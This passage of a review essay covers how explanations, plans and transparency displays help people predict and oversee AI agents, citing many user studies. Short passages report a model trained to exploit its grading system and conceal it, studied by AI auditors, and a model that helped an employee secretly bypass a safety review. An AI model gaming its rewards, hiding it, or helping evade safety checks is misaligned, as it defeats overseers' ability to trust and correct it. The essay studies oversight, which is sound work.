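Some evidence also points against the stronger claim that explanations help only through verification. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Nobody can verify whether a review is fake just by reading it. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI system's verdict, without showing the verdict, improved people's judgements slightly, though showing the verdict helped far more. Perhaps people learned from the highlights what to look for.

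Audits are a more important exception for oversight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading system and to conceal this. The model showed odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal activity worked out the motive even without access to the training data. They did not find significantly more of the odd habits, but the descriptions helped them connect the habits they had found to a common cause, which is what comprehension should do. However, the auditors were AI systems, and descriptions from a later layer did not reveal the motive.

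The theory therefore seems most useful for overseers who have to approve or reject individual actions. For a proposed merge, a designer could show the two customers' first names and dates of birth side by side, with the agent's reason underneath. The engineer can then see that these are two people, even if the agent's reason is convincing. But an investigator trying to find out why the agent keeps merging relatives needs the reason itself and a way to test it.

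## Explanations that help an overseer predict what the AI will do

An engineer who knows exactly why an agent merged a mother's customer record with her daughter's may still need to predict what the agent will do in the next batch, how it would treat a company whose 30 employees share one phone number, and what would make it keep relatives' records separate. Each of these predictions calls for a different kind of explanation.

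| Prediction | Suitable explanations | When they go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent will do next | A displayed plan | When the agent revises the plan |
| What it would do in other circumstances | Examples of its behaviour in important situations; rules and limits; the model's own explanation | When someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools |
| What change would produce a different result | Counterfactual examples | After the same changes, or when another detail of the case changes |

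### Displayed plans

A displayed plan is the simplest aid to predicting the next step, because the overseer can read the prediction instead of working it out. It becomes less reliable over more steps. If an agent has a 90% chance of carrying out each of six steps as listed, and the chances are independent, the overseer can be 90% sure of the next step but only 53% sure of the whole plan (0.9⁶). With 20 steps, confidence in the whole plan falls to 12%.

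Agents may revise their plans when a step fails or they learn something new. An overseer who is still reading the old plan may then predict the wrong actions, so the display has to show the current plan and mark what changed. It can also list in advance what would make the agent depart from the plan, such as "if a batch fails twice, skip it". Some revisions should need fresh approval, since an engineer who approved merging records has not approved deleting them.

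Even an accurate plan can mislead people about the outcome. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied whether people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people fix poor plans and errors in execution, but it did not make their trust match the results. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also required considerable mental effort, and in some tasks people made the plan worse.

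Someone can correctly predict every step of a flight booking without noticing that one step uses the wrong date. A plan would be easier to judge if it also gave the expected result of each step. If the database agent's plan includes an estimate of about 12,000 merges, the engineer can question that number beforehand and compare it with the actual count during the run.

### Examples of behaviour in important situations

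A plan covers only one run, so an overseer can learn little from it about how the agent would act in other circumstances. For agents that learn by trial and reward, researchers have tried to address this with policy summaries, which are short selections of the agent's behaviour. Nobody can watch an agent in every possible situation, so the main problem is choosing which situations to show.

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes an agent's behavior by picking situations where the agent's choice has a big effect on the outcome, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains. A common measure of this effect is the gap between the value the agent expects from its best action and from its worst. In an open field, a robot might expect 10 points from its best move and 9 from its worst, a gap of 1. At the edge of a cliff, it might expect 10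 points from stopping and −100 from going on, a gap of 110, so the summary would show the cliff. It would also include the moments before and after for context, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

This way of choosing can hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents with very different abilities may behave alike in the most important situations, so their summaries would look much the same. An overseer deciding whether to accept an updated agent would learn more from situations where the old and new versions act differently.

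People also draw different conclusions from the same examples. Suppose a robot turns left at a red door because a key lies to the left. One viewer might expect it to turn left at every red door, while another might realise that it is heading for the key and expect it to turn right when the key is on the right. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) tested summaries designed for each of these ways of reasoning. People saw a summary and then predicted the agent's actions in situations the summary had left out. Later researchers concluded from such experiments that people's understanding of an agent depends heavily on which examples they see.

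A written summary can state the pattern directly. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 episodes of each agent's behaviour, converted them to text and had a language model describe the agent's habits. According to one summary, an agent usually avoided moving obstacles but sometimes made unnecessary turns when the obstacles were close together. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips and were at least as good at identifying an agent from a summary as from clips. But identifying an agent only requires matching a description to behaviour, which is easier than predicting what the agent will do somewhere new.

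An agent built on a language model doesn't usually give a numerical value for each possible action, so a designer would have to choose the examples differently. Sensible choices include irreversible actions and cases where the agent behaves differently from one run to the next. For the database agent, the examples could include twins, a father and son with the same name, and the 30 employees who share one phone number. The engineer can rerun these examples on a copy of the database whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

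### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example pairs an input with an altered version that produces a different result. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function that generated random numbers. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and the model misstated the range of numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so someone who wants a correct answer can try renaming them.

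Renaming just "max" reduced the error rate from 87% to about 17%, and renaming just "min" reduced it to about 7%. An overseer who saw only the example in which both names changed could wrongly conclude that both had to change.

The researchers also collected 30 responses to each version. This matters because a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. If an overseer runs each version once and gets two different answers, the edit may not have caused the difference.

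A useful counterfactual example must involve something the overseer can change, such as the agent's matching rule. Trying a new rule on a copy of the database is the safest way to find out whether it works. Each investigation by Karvonen and colleagues involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost roughly $1 to $2, so testing a change can be cheap compared with relying on a prediction.

### Rules and limits

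A rule can cover many cases, but people have to be able to apply it. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. One group saw rules in the form of a small decision tree, another saw weights showing how much each attribute counted towards the result, and a third saw a mixture of the two.

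Rules helped while people could see them. With the rules in view, people were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine, compared with 63.9% for both when they had to remember the rules. Weights were easier to remember, and people who had learned them scored 72.3% on wine with no explanation in view. But weights were less helpful for mushrooms, where the attributes interacted in more complicated ways, and people scored only 65.6% with the weights in view. Designers who choose rules should keep them on the screen.

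People then had to change one attribute so that the network would give a different answer, which they found harder than predicting its output. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. The two tasks are not directly comparable, because someone who guesses between two outputs will be right half the time, but the low scores show that people given an explanation of a decision may still not know how to change it.

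One reason is that the rules only approximated the network. They agreed with it on 90% of the test cases, but the network did not necessarily change its answer at the same point as a rule did. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' simulations of how people reason, changes that went well past the rule's threshold succeeded more often.

A rule that a language model says it follows can be even less reliable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, so anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

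Limits that software enforces, such as a block on deletions, are the easiest to rely on. But a limit only helps the engineer predict what won't happen, and the agent may be able to cause the same damage another way. An agent that can't delete a record might still overwrite every field with a blank.

### Early tests of simulatability with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first human tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations on simulatability. Thirty-two students gave more than 2,100 answers predicting the outputs of two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for people's incomes, before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases that the classifiers got right and wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the correct answer.

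Only two results were statistically significant. LIME, a feature attribution method, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. Explanations that compared a case with similar known examples raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points. Counterfactual examples, which showed a series of edits that changed the output, raised it by only 2.5 points, with a margin of error of almost 12 points.

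Even the two successes are uncertain, because the study reported 20 comparisons and about one would look significant by chance alone. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the study could also have missed moderately useful explanations. Students' ratings of the explanations did not seem to predict which ones would help.

### Language models' explanations of themselves

More recent studies test the explanations that language models write for their own answers, usually with other language models as the predictors. Most use the two-phase test, in which the predictor guesses the model's answers to altered questions, first without the explanation and then with it.

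In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes/no questions that require general knowledge. They had language models write some of the altered versions of these questions, and made others with "pragmatic perturbations", changes based on how people interpret language. For example, they changed "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", replaced a word with a related one, added a relevant fact, or reversed an assumption behind the question.

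Explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B raised the accuracy of a weaker AI predictor by about 30 percentage points on average and that of a stronger one by about 15. The models' step-by-step reasoning helped about as much as justifications written after the answer.

People gained much less from explanations. Twenty-eight participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. With 700 predictions in each phase, the margin of error on that difference is about five points, so the explanations may not have helped at all. Yet participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. When the altered question reversed an assumption, they were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing.

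The participants' notes suggest that they predicted better when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and worse when it contained a persuasive detail that did not determine the answer. For instance, one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would consider police officers to be in danger.

Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small models answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to the second question in each pair.

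| Explanation of the first answer | Average gain in exact matches |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 points |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 13.8 points |
| The model's justification after answering | 3.5 points |
| The same kind of attribution, rewritten fluently by a language model | 2.1 points |
| The most influential word or phrase | −0.3 points |

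The fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of quoting the sentence, so smoother text isn't necessarily more useful. Justifications written after the answer also did far worse here than in the study with yes/no questions. The tasks and models differed, and either could be the reason. Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning probably came from help with the passage rather than knowledge of the model.

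### The positive result from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues make the strongest case that models' explanations of themselves are useful. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most tasks involved a short profile and a yes/no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The second case in each pair was another realistic profile that differed from the first in at most two details. Five language models predicted the tested models' answers.

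Explanations from every model improved the average accuracy of the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, the researchers also calculated the gain as a share of the maximum possible:

**normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)**

An increase from 62% to 71%, for example, is 9 points out of a possible 38, or 24%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. Task averages ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas like the one above to almost 43% for diabetes.

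Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3 32B, the normalised gain was 35.6%, and a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 34.9% and 91%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped the predictors more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but the other model's explanations still provided roughly 90% of the benefit.

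Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened more often when the altered case differed in certain details. In the breast cancer data, for instance, it was 1.83 times as common when the change involved radiation therapy. An organisation could use the same calculation to find which kinds of change its own system explains badly.

### The negative result from ordinary conversations

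Karvonen and colleagues studied much less tidy behaviour. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with users, and looked for unexpected responses such as the mistake about random numbers. They then edited the prompts to find the causes. Each predictor read the conversation and judged whether a particular edit would substantially change the behaviour.

The researchers asked two models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B, to explain their own behaviour, but the explanations did not help any of the five predictors. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from earlier investigations, each of which listed likely causes and the experiments that supported them. The training did not consistently make the models easier to predict. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations'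 confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

A model's reasoning can sound natural and still point to the wrong cause. When asked to choose two programmes from a list of 14, Qwen3 8B always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

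Tools that read a model's internal activity, including the natural language autoencoder, did not help either. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned the behaviour and the part of the prompt responsible for it, but they explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. These tools may still help uncover hidden goals, as they have in audits of specially trained models.

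It worked better to train the same two models on a narrower task, answering yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, and came close to the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8. However, an overseer must first think of the right edit to ask about, whereas a good explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had considered.

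### What might reconcile the findings

| Study | What the predictor had to work out | Predictor | Effect of the models' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, yes/no questions | The answer to an altered question | Two language models | About +15 and +30 points |
| | | 28 people | +2 points, possibly chance |
| Hong and Roth, passages | The answer to another question about the passage | GPT-5-mini | +3 to +24 points, depending on type |
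| Mayne and colleagues | The verdict on a similar profile | Five language models | +4 to +11 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change unexpected behaviour | Five language models | None before training; mixed after it |

The difference most likely comes from the task, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient's profile contains about ten details, so an explanation that mentions age and blood pressure has a good chance of covering whatever changes in the next profile. A real conversation can differ in many more ways, such as the order of a list or the name of a parameter, and the model's explanation may not mention the one that matters. The researchers also selected strange behaviour and mistakes, whose causes are probably harder to state than those of an ordinary diagnosis.

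The choice of model probably isn't the main reason, because both studies included models from the Qwen 3 family. Nor is training, because the explanations in the second study were already unhelpful before the models were trained.

The predictor's strength explains another part of the pattern. If an explanation points to the right prediction 70% of the time, a predictor that would be right 60% of the time alone gains ten percentage points by following it, while one that would be right 80% of the time loses ten. A strong predictor should ignore such an explanation, but that is hard when the explanation is confident and detailed. The same could happen with people. An engineer who has worked with the customer database for years may do worse with explanations that help a new colleague, so a test should include both experienced and new engineers and report their results separately.

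### Rare, harmful and long-running behaviour

Success on altered questions is little evidence of how well a predictor anticipates rare behaviour. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 cases. A random test of 7,000 cases would include about seven harmful ones. Even if a predictor got all seven right, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as 35%, because a predictor with that error rate would still get all seven right about 5% of the time. A designer who cares about these cases has to find or create many more of them.

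Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no obvious reason to hide anything, and they leave open whether their result would hold for a model with a reason to hide something, such as harmful behaviour. They also warn that an average gain may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

There is some evidence on harmful behaviour, because Karvonen and colleagues included conversations from an automated tool that tries to provoke misconduct. In one, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and experiments traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". The models trained on yes/no questions also improved at predicting behaviour in these conversations. But this doesn't show that a model would answer truthfully if it were trying to avoid detection.

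Long runs are different because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one. Suppose the database agent merges a mother's record with her daughter's, so that the combined record contains both email addresses. The combined record may then match the father's, which wasn't close enough to either record before. An engineer could correctly predict the agent's decision on every original pair of records and still not foresee that it would merge the whole family. A better test is to run the agent in full on a copy of the database, pausing it at times so the engineer can predict what the records will look like an hour later.

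### Whether AI predictors can stand in for people

Most of the positive results come from AI predictors, so how much these results matter for human oversight depends on whether people would respond in the same way. In the one direct comparison, Hong and Roth's study with yes/no questions, the AI predictor and the human participants gave the same prediction only about 60% of the time. This is discouraging, because random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

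The AI predictors could decline to make a prediction when the original answer seemed to give them no basis for one, whereas people always had to guess. Some of the AI predictors' improvement may therefore have come from answering more often.

Another problem is that an AI predictor can largely bypass the explanation, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using equal numbers of cases that the classifiers got right and wrong. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifiers.

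Explanations then made little difference, even when their quality varied. One method described the category "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Predictors averaged 71.2% with either method on the set of professions that included dentists. Explanations helped more on a harder task, where predictors had to distinguish emotions such as anger and annoyance.

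Hiding the category names doesn't solve this. Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class 0" and tested an explanation that only revealed which label meant "surgeon". It beat all the real explanation methods, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a check, along with extra cases that the classifier gets wrong.

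An AI predictor can therefore make a useless explanation look good. It can also make a useful one look bad if it is strong enough to predict the system from the conversation alone. The explanation then adds nothing for the predictor, though it might still help a person who knows less or has less time to read.

A computer model of human reasoning might be a closer substitute. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built one that simulates forgetting, errors and the tendency to avoid effort. Its average accuracy was within about two percentage points of people's at predicting outputs, and within about 5.5 points at finding a change. But they had adjusted it to fit the same participants, so this doesn't show how well it would predict new people. They recommend using it to improve a design before a user study, not to replace the study.

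Tests with AI predictors apply more directly when the predictor used in practice will also be an AI, such as a monitor that forecasts an agent's next actions and alerts the engineer. The engineer must still decide whether to believe the forecast, and in Hong and Roth's study, people's confidence rose far more than their accuracy.

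## Combining the levels: experiments on awareness, workload and performance

An engineer overseeing the agent that merges customer records could see its action log, its reasons and a forecast of its next steps on one screen. But each addition takes time and attention to read. Researchers have tested whether the additions help by giving people one level of information, then two, then three. Information beyond the bare facts usually helped, but the display with the most information was not always the best.

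### The transparency model of Chen and colleagues

Many of these experiments use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It lists what an agent's display should contain. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the model, describes its levels:

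- Level 1: the agent's current state, goals and plans
- Level 2: its reasoning, including the constraints it considered
- Level 3: what it expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed, and how uncertain it is

The model's three levels correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review of the research, describes Endsley's levels as building on one another but calls the model's levels independent, so a designer could leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the agent's proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasons. Nobody had tested this suggestion at the time of the review.

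The numbering can mislead. The model puts plans at level 1, although a running agent's plan mainly supports projection.

### Adding one level at a time

An early experiment by Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, found almost no effect on awareness. In it, 45 students watched a map on which a small robotic vehicle travelled with soldiers. One group of 15 saw only the current state of the robot's resources, such as its battery. A second group also saw zones that could help or harm the robot, which could explain why its resources had changed. The third group also saw the robot's predicted resources at the end of the route and its level of certainty about each zone.

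The three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the four questions used to compare them. The researchers left out a question about why a resource had fallen because the first group's display did not contain the answer. The first group scored 31% on that question, and the second and third scored 86% and 79%. None of the eight questions clearly asked for a prediction, so the experiment could not show whether the forecast helped people make one.

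Selkowitz and colleagues later tested four displays for the same robot, and this time asked about the future. Each participant used every display while also watching for threats, and the researchers paused the simulation to ask SAGAT-style questions. According to Bhaskara, perception scores did not differ, and adding the robot's main reason for acting made no significant difference to comprehension. Adding the forecast as well raised comprehension and projection scores above those with facts and reasons alone. Showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain, and participants reported about the same workload with all four displays.

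A forecast can apparently improve comprehension even when a stated reason does not. This may be because a person who sees that a route would drain the battery can work out why the robot might avoid it, while a person who sees an icon for the robot's main motive has to guess more.

Extra detail can also undo the benefit of giving reasons. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw both the reason and how old the information was. The second group accepted fewer wrong recommendations than either of the others. The 2018 review suggests that people found the age of the information ambiguous, though it seems useful for judging whether the fog may have lifted.

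The people who made the fewest of these mistakes also rated RoboLeader lowest for trust and usability. When Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment with more information about both routes, the reasons seemed to hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

The best result for a full display comes from Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended one of two plans for each mission. With each display, the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions. The table shows how people responded, using figures Bhaskara reports.

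| Information shown | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% | 45% |
| The plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 33% |
| The plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% |

Reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. The notes on uncertainty barely changed how often people accepted good plans, but they cut the share of bad plans accepted from 33% to 19%. Decision time and reported workload did not differ significantly between the displays.

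A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated forecasts from uncertainty. People again performed best with everything on the screen, but they took longer to decide and gave the full display the lowest usability score.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) compared a basic display with one that covered all three levels. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions with an agent that was right 75% of the time. With the fuller display, they used the agent's advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

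Half of the students also saw whether the agent was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, but this brought no overall benefit. When the agent was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both its wrong and its right advice. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a typical note was that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain. Such a note gives a person something more specific to think about than a confidence label, which is only a general reason for caution.

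In other experiments with similar tasks, transparency was less helpful for catching the agent's errors. The 2024 article cites two by Tatasciore and colleagues in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the agent, so it helped them accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparent displays rejected fewer wrong recommendations. More transparent displays can therefore cause overreliance, even when they improve overall accuracy.

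Another limitation of most of these experiments is that they add each level to the previous ones, so no participant sees a forecast without also seeing reasons. The results show whether an extra level helps, but not whether it would work alone. They also can't fully separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the amount.

### Ship navigators and the wider evidence

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022) and found an overall trend towards a benefit from transparency, although results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display. They consider the effect on awareness and performance promising for people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, and found no increase in workload.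 Their conclusion does not extend to people who only monitor, which is a significant gap because someone watching a seven-hour run spends most of it monitoring.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, now a team of four, then tested professionals in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024). They asked 34 ship navigators to interpret a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. The navigators worked through 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

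More transparency improved awareness without raising workload, but the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. A workload questionnaire would not have measured this delay, which could matter a great deal if a navigator has only seconds to act, though it may not when the ships are far apart.

Complex traffic lowered the navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed them down whichever display they used, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on comprehension. Navigators with more information still understood the system's reasoning in busy traffic. This suggests keeping reasons available for complicated cases even if people rarely need them in simple ones.

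The researchers chose the displayed information carefully, which may have contributed to these results. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes the experiment, reports that they carried out a goal-directed task analysis with 11 navigators and then developed the display in workshops with five. A display that just exposed more of the system's internal data might not have done as well.

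### Two experiments in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports separate experiments on awareness and performance that used the same task. In the video game Minecraft, a person and a robot work together on a four-level house made of 89 blocks and other items. The robot gathers materials and crafts some items, but only the person can build.

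The robot first infers whether the person is building, chopping or crafting, then chooses its own action. It makes each choice with a small decision tree, a branching diagram in which the answers to a few questions lead to one of four results. The researchers compared three displays:

- no explanation
- a status message with only the results, such as "Mine Cobblestone"
- the decision trees themselves, with the current path highlighted

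In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the researchers stopped the game and asked three multiple-choice questions at each level of awareness, so each person gave 15 answers per level for each display.

The status message raised comprehension only. The decision trees raised comprehension further and also improved projection. Neither explanation changed perception, probably because all three displays already showed the robot's view of the game.

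A message naming the robot's action improved comprehension but not perception, even though Sanneman and Shah's scheme places actions under perception. The comprehension questions covered what the robot could do and what it took into account when deciding, and a status such as "Human is Chopping" shows that the robot considers the person's activity. The level that an explanation improves therefore depends partly on what people can already see and what the test covers.

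In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience played the game themselves. They built the house alone, then three more times with what they believed were three different robots. All three ran the same program, and only the display changed. For half of the participants, the explanations also covered what the robot thought the person was doing. The researchers measured how long each pair took to finish the house.

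Participants' times when building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers classified the 17 faster participants as experts and the 13 slower ones as novices. The table combines results from both experiments and compares each explanation with no explanation.

| | Status message | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No significant change | No significant change |
| Comprehension | Higher | Higher, and above the status message |
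| Projection | No significant change | Higher |
| Novices' building time | Faster | No significant change |
| Experts' building time | Slower (both explanations analysed together) | Slower (both explanations analysed together) |

Novices were also significantly faster with the status message than with the decision trees. Experts were slower when the explanations included the robot's view of what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a helpful robot, so reading about it slowed them down more than it helped.

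This is plausible, but the second experiment did not measure awareness, so it can't show that experts understood the robot better while working more slowly. The researchers also divided the participants after seeing their building times, and the result for experts was only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). Other small groups might respond differently.

Building speed is also a poor measure of oversight. The researchers designed the robot to be helpful and gave participants no dangerous errors to catch, so participants could not prevent any by spending time reading its decision trees. An overseer who has to stop a harmful action might reasonably accept a delay that would annoy someone building a house.

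The decision trees did not significantly speed up either group. However, compared with the robot that gave no explanation, participants rated the robot with decision trees as a better teammate, felt closer to it and thought it more intelligent.

### Why a visible model can hide its mistakes

An explanation can also help people at one level and harm them at another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone in a given experiment saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted price. The model used either two of those facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight, and only some people could see its formula.

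The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. The others had to guess their model's prediction before seeing it. People who could see the two-fact formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, guessed most accurately. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model, although following them would have improved their estimates.

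The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms because it did not account for the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. This problem was caused by the formula being visible, not by its using fewer facts. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, produced the same result.

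The researchers think the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. If so, it improved projection (predicting the model's output) but harmed perception (noticing something unusual about the apartment). People may also have made higher estimates of their own because they had just guessed a high price.

Two more experiments support the first explanation and suggest remedies. In one experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the mistake. In the other, 800 people did not have to guess the model's output, so no earlier guess could influence them, but the visible formula was still harmful. Half of them saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped them correct the model, and the formula made no significant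 difference among those who saw it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had themselves noticed from the formula how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, and used this to find apartments it would get wrong. The same information can therefore help an auditor who has time to look for weaknesses but distract someone judging one case after another.

The participants were members of the public using a simple formula, and the apartment with three bathrooms was invented, so it had no true price. A professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. But overseers of AI agents could easily make a similar mistake. An engineer who has studied a matching rule closely may predict its merges well and still not notice that the next batch contains companies instead of people.

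### Objections to steps and to individual awareness

Endsley argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that the three levels are ascending but not a fixed sequence. This was a reply to critics who object that the levels imply people notice facts, then interpret them and then predict, when people often start with an expectation and look for facts that fit it. In Endsley's account, someone who can predict events has better awareness than someone who only notices them, but people can use a mental model to predict before they have all the facts, and can then use the prediction to guide where they look. Boyce and colleagues similarly describe awareness as switching between goals and details, and warn that someone who concentrates on either can miss the other.

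This reply fits the experiments better than a strict sequence would, since a forecast improved comprehension in Selkowitz and colleagues' study. But the more freely the levels influence one another, the less the theory predicts about which display will work. The levels are still useful for sorting what people need to know and for writing test questions, but designers have to run experiments to find out how an explanation affects each one.

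A second objection, from Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues, is that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and displays rather than to individuals. They call this distributed situation awareness. On this view, no single person needs all the information, as long as each piece reaches whoever needs it in time. Questioning one person during a freeze can therefore miss the real problem, such as a warning that nobody passed on.

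Endsley responds that displays and databases hold information, but only people are aware of it. Each team member needs the awareness their job requires, and some of that awareness has to be shared.

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "awareness", but it has practical consequences. In the Everglades crash, the altimeters showed the descent and a chime sounded, yet neither pilot noticed. If we look at the whole system, we naturally ask why the warning failed to reach them. We can also consider having software do some of the monitoring, for example by comparing an agent's deletions with the approved plan.

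However, if only an engineer can stop the agent, oversight ultimately depends on what the engineer knows. AI monitors also make Endsley's distinction less clear because, unlike an altimeter, they can interpret events and make forecasts. A designer can use both approaches by tracing where each fact goes and then testing whether the person responsible for the decision knows it.

### How closely awareness tracks performance

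*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* found that better awareness is only moderately associated with better performance, based on 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. Of the seven factors it linked to awareness, the type of task had the strongest association. Awareness scores from a cockpit or a video game are therefore a weak guide to how well the same kind of display would work for someone overseeing an AI agent.

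A separate meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues covered 678 results from 77 papers. It found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, somewhat below the 0.29 from their earlier reanalysis. The plausible range for a single result was from −0.15 to 0.60.

If both scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that a person with above-average awareness also performs above average is:

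**chance = ½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π**

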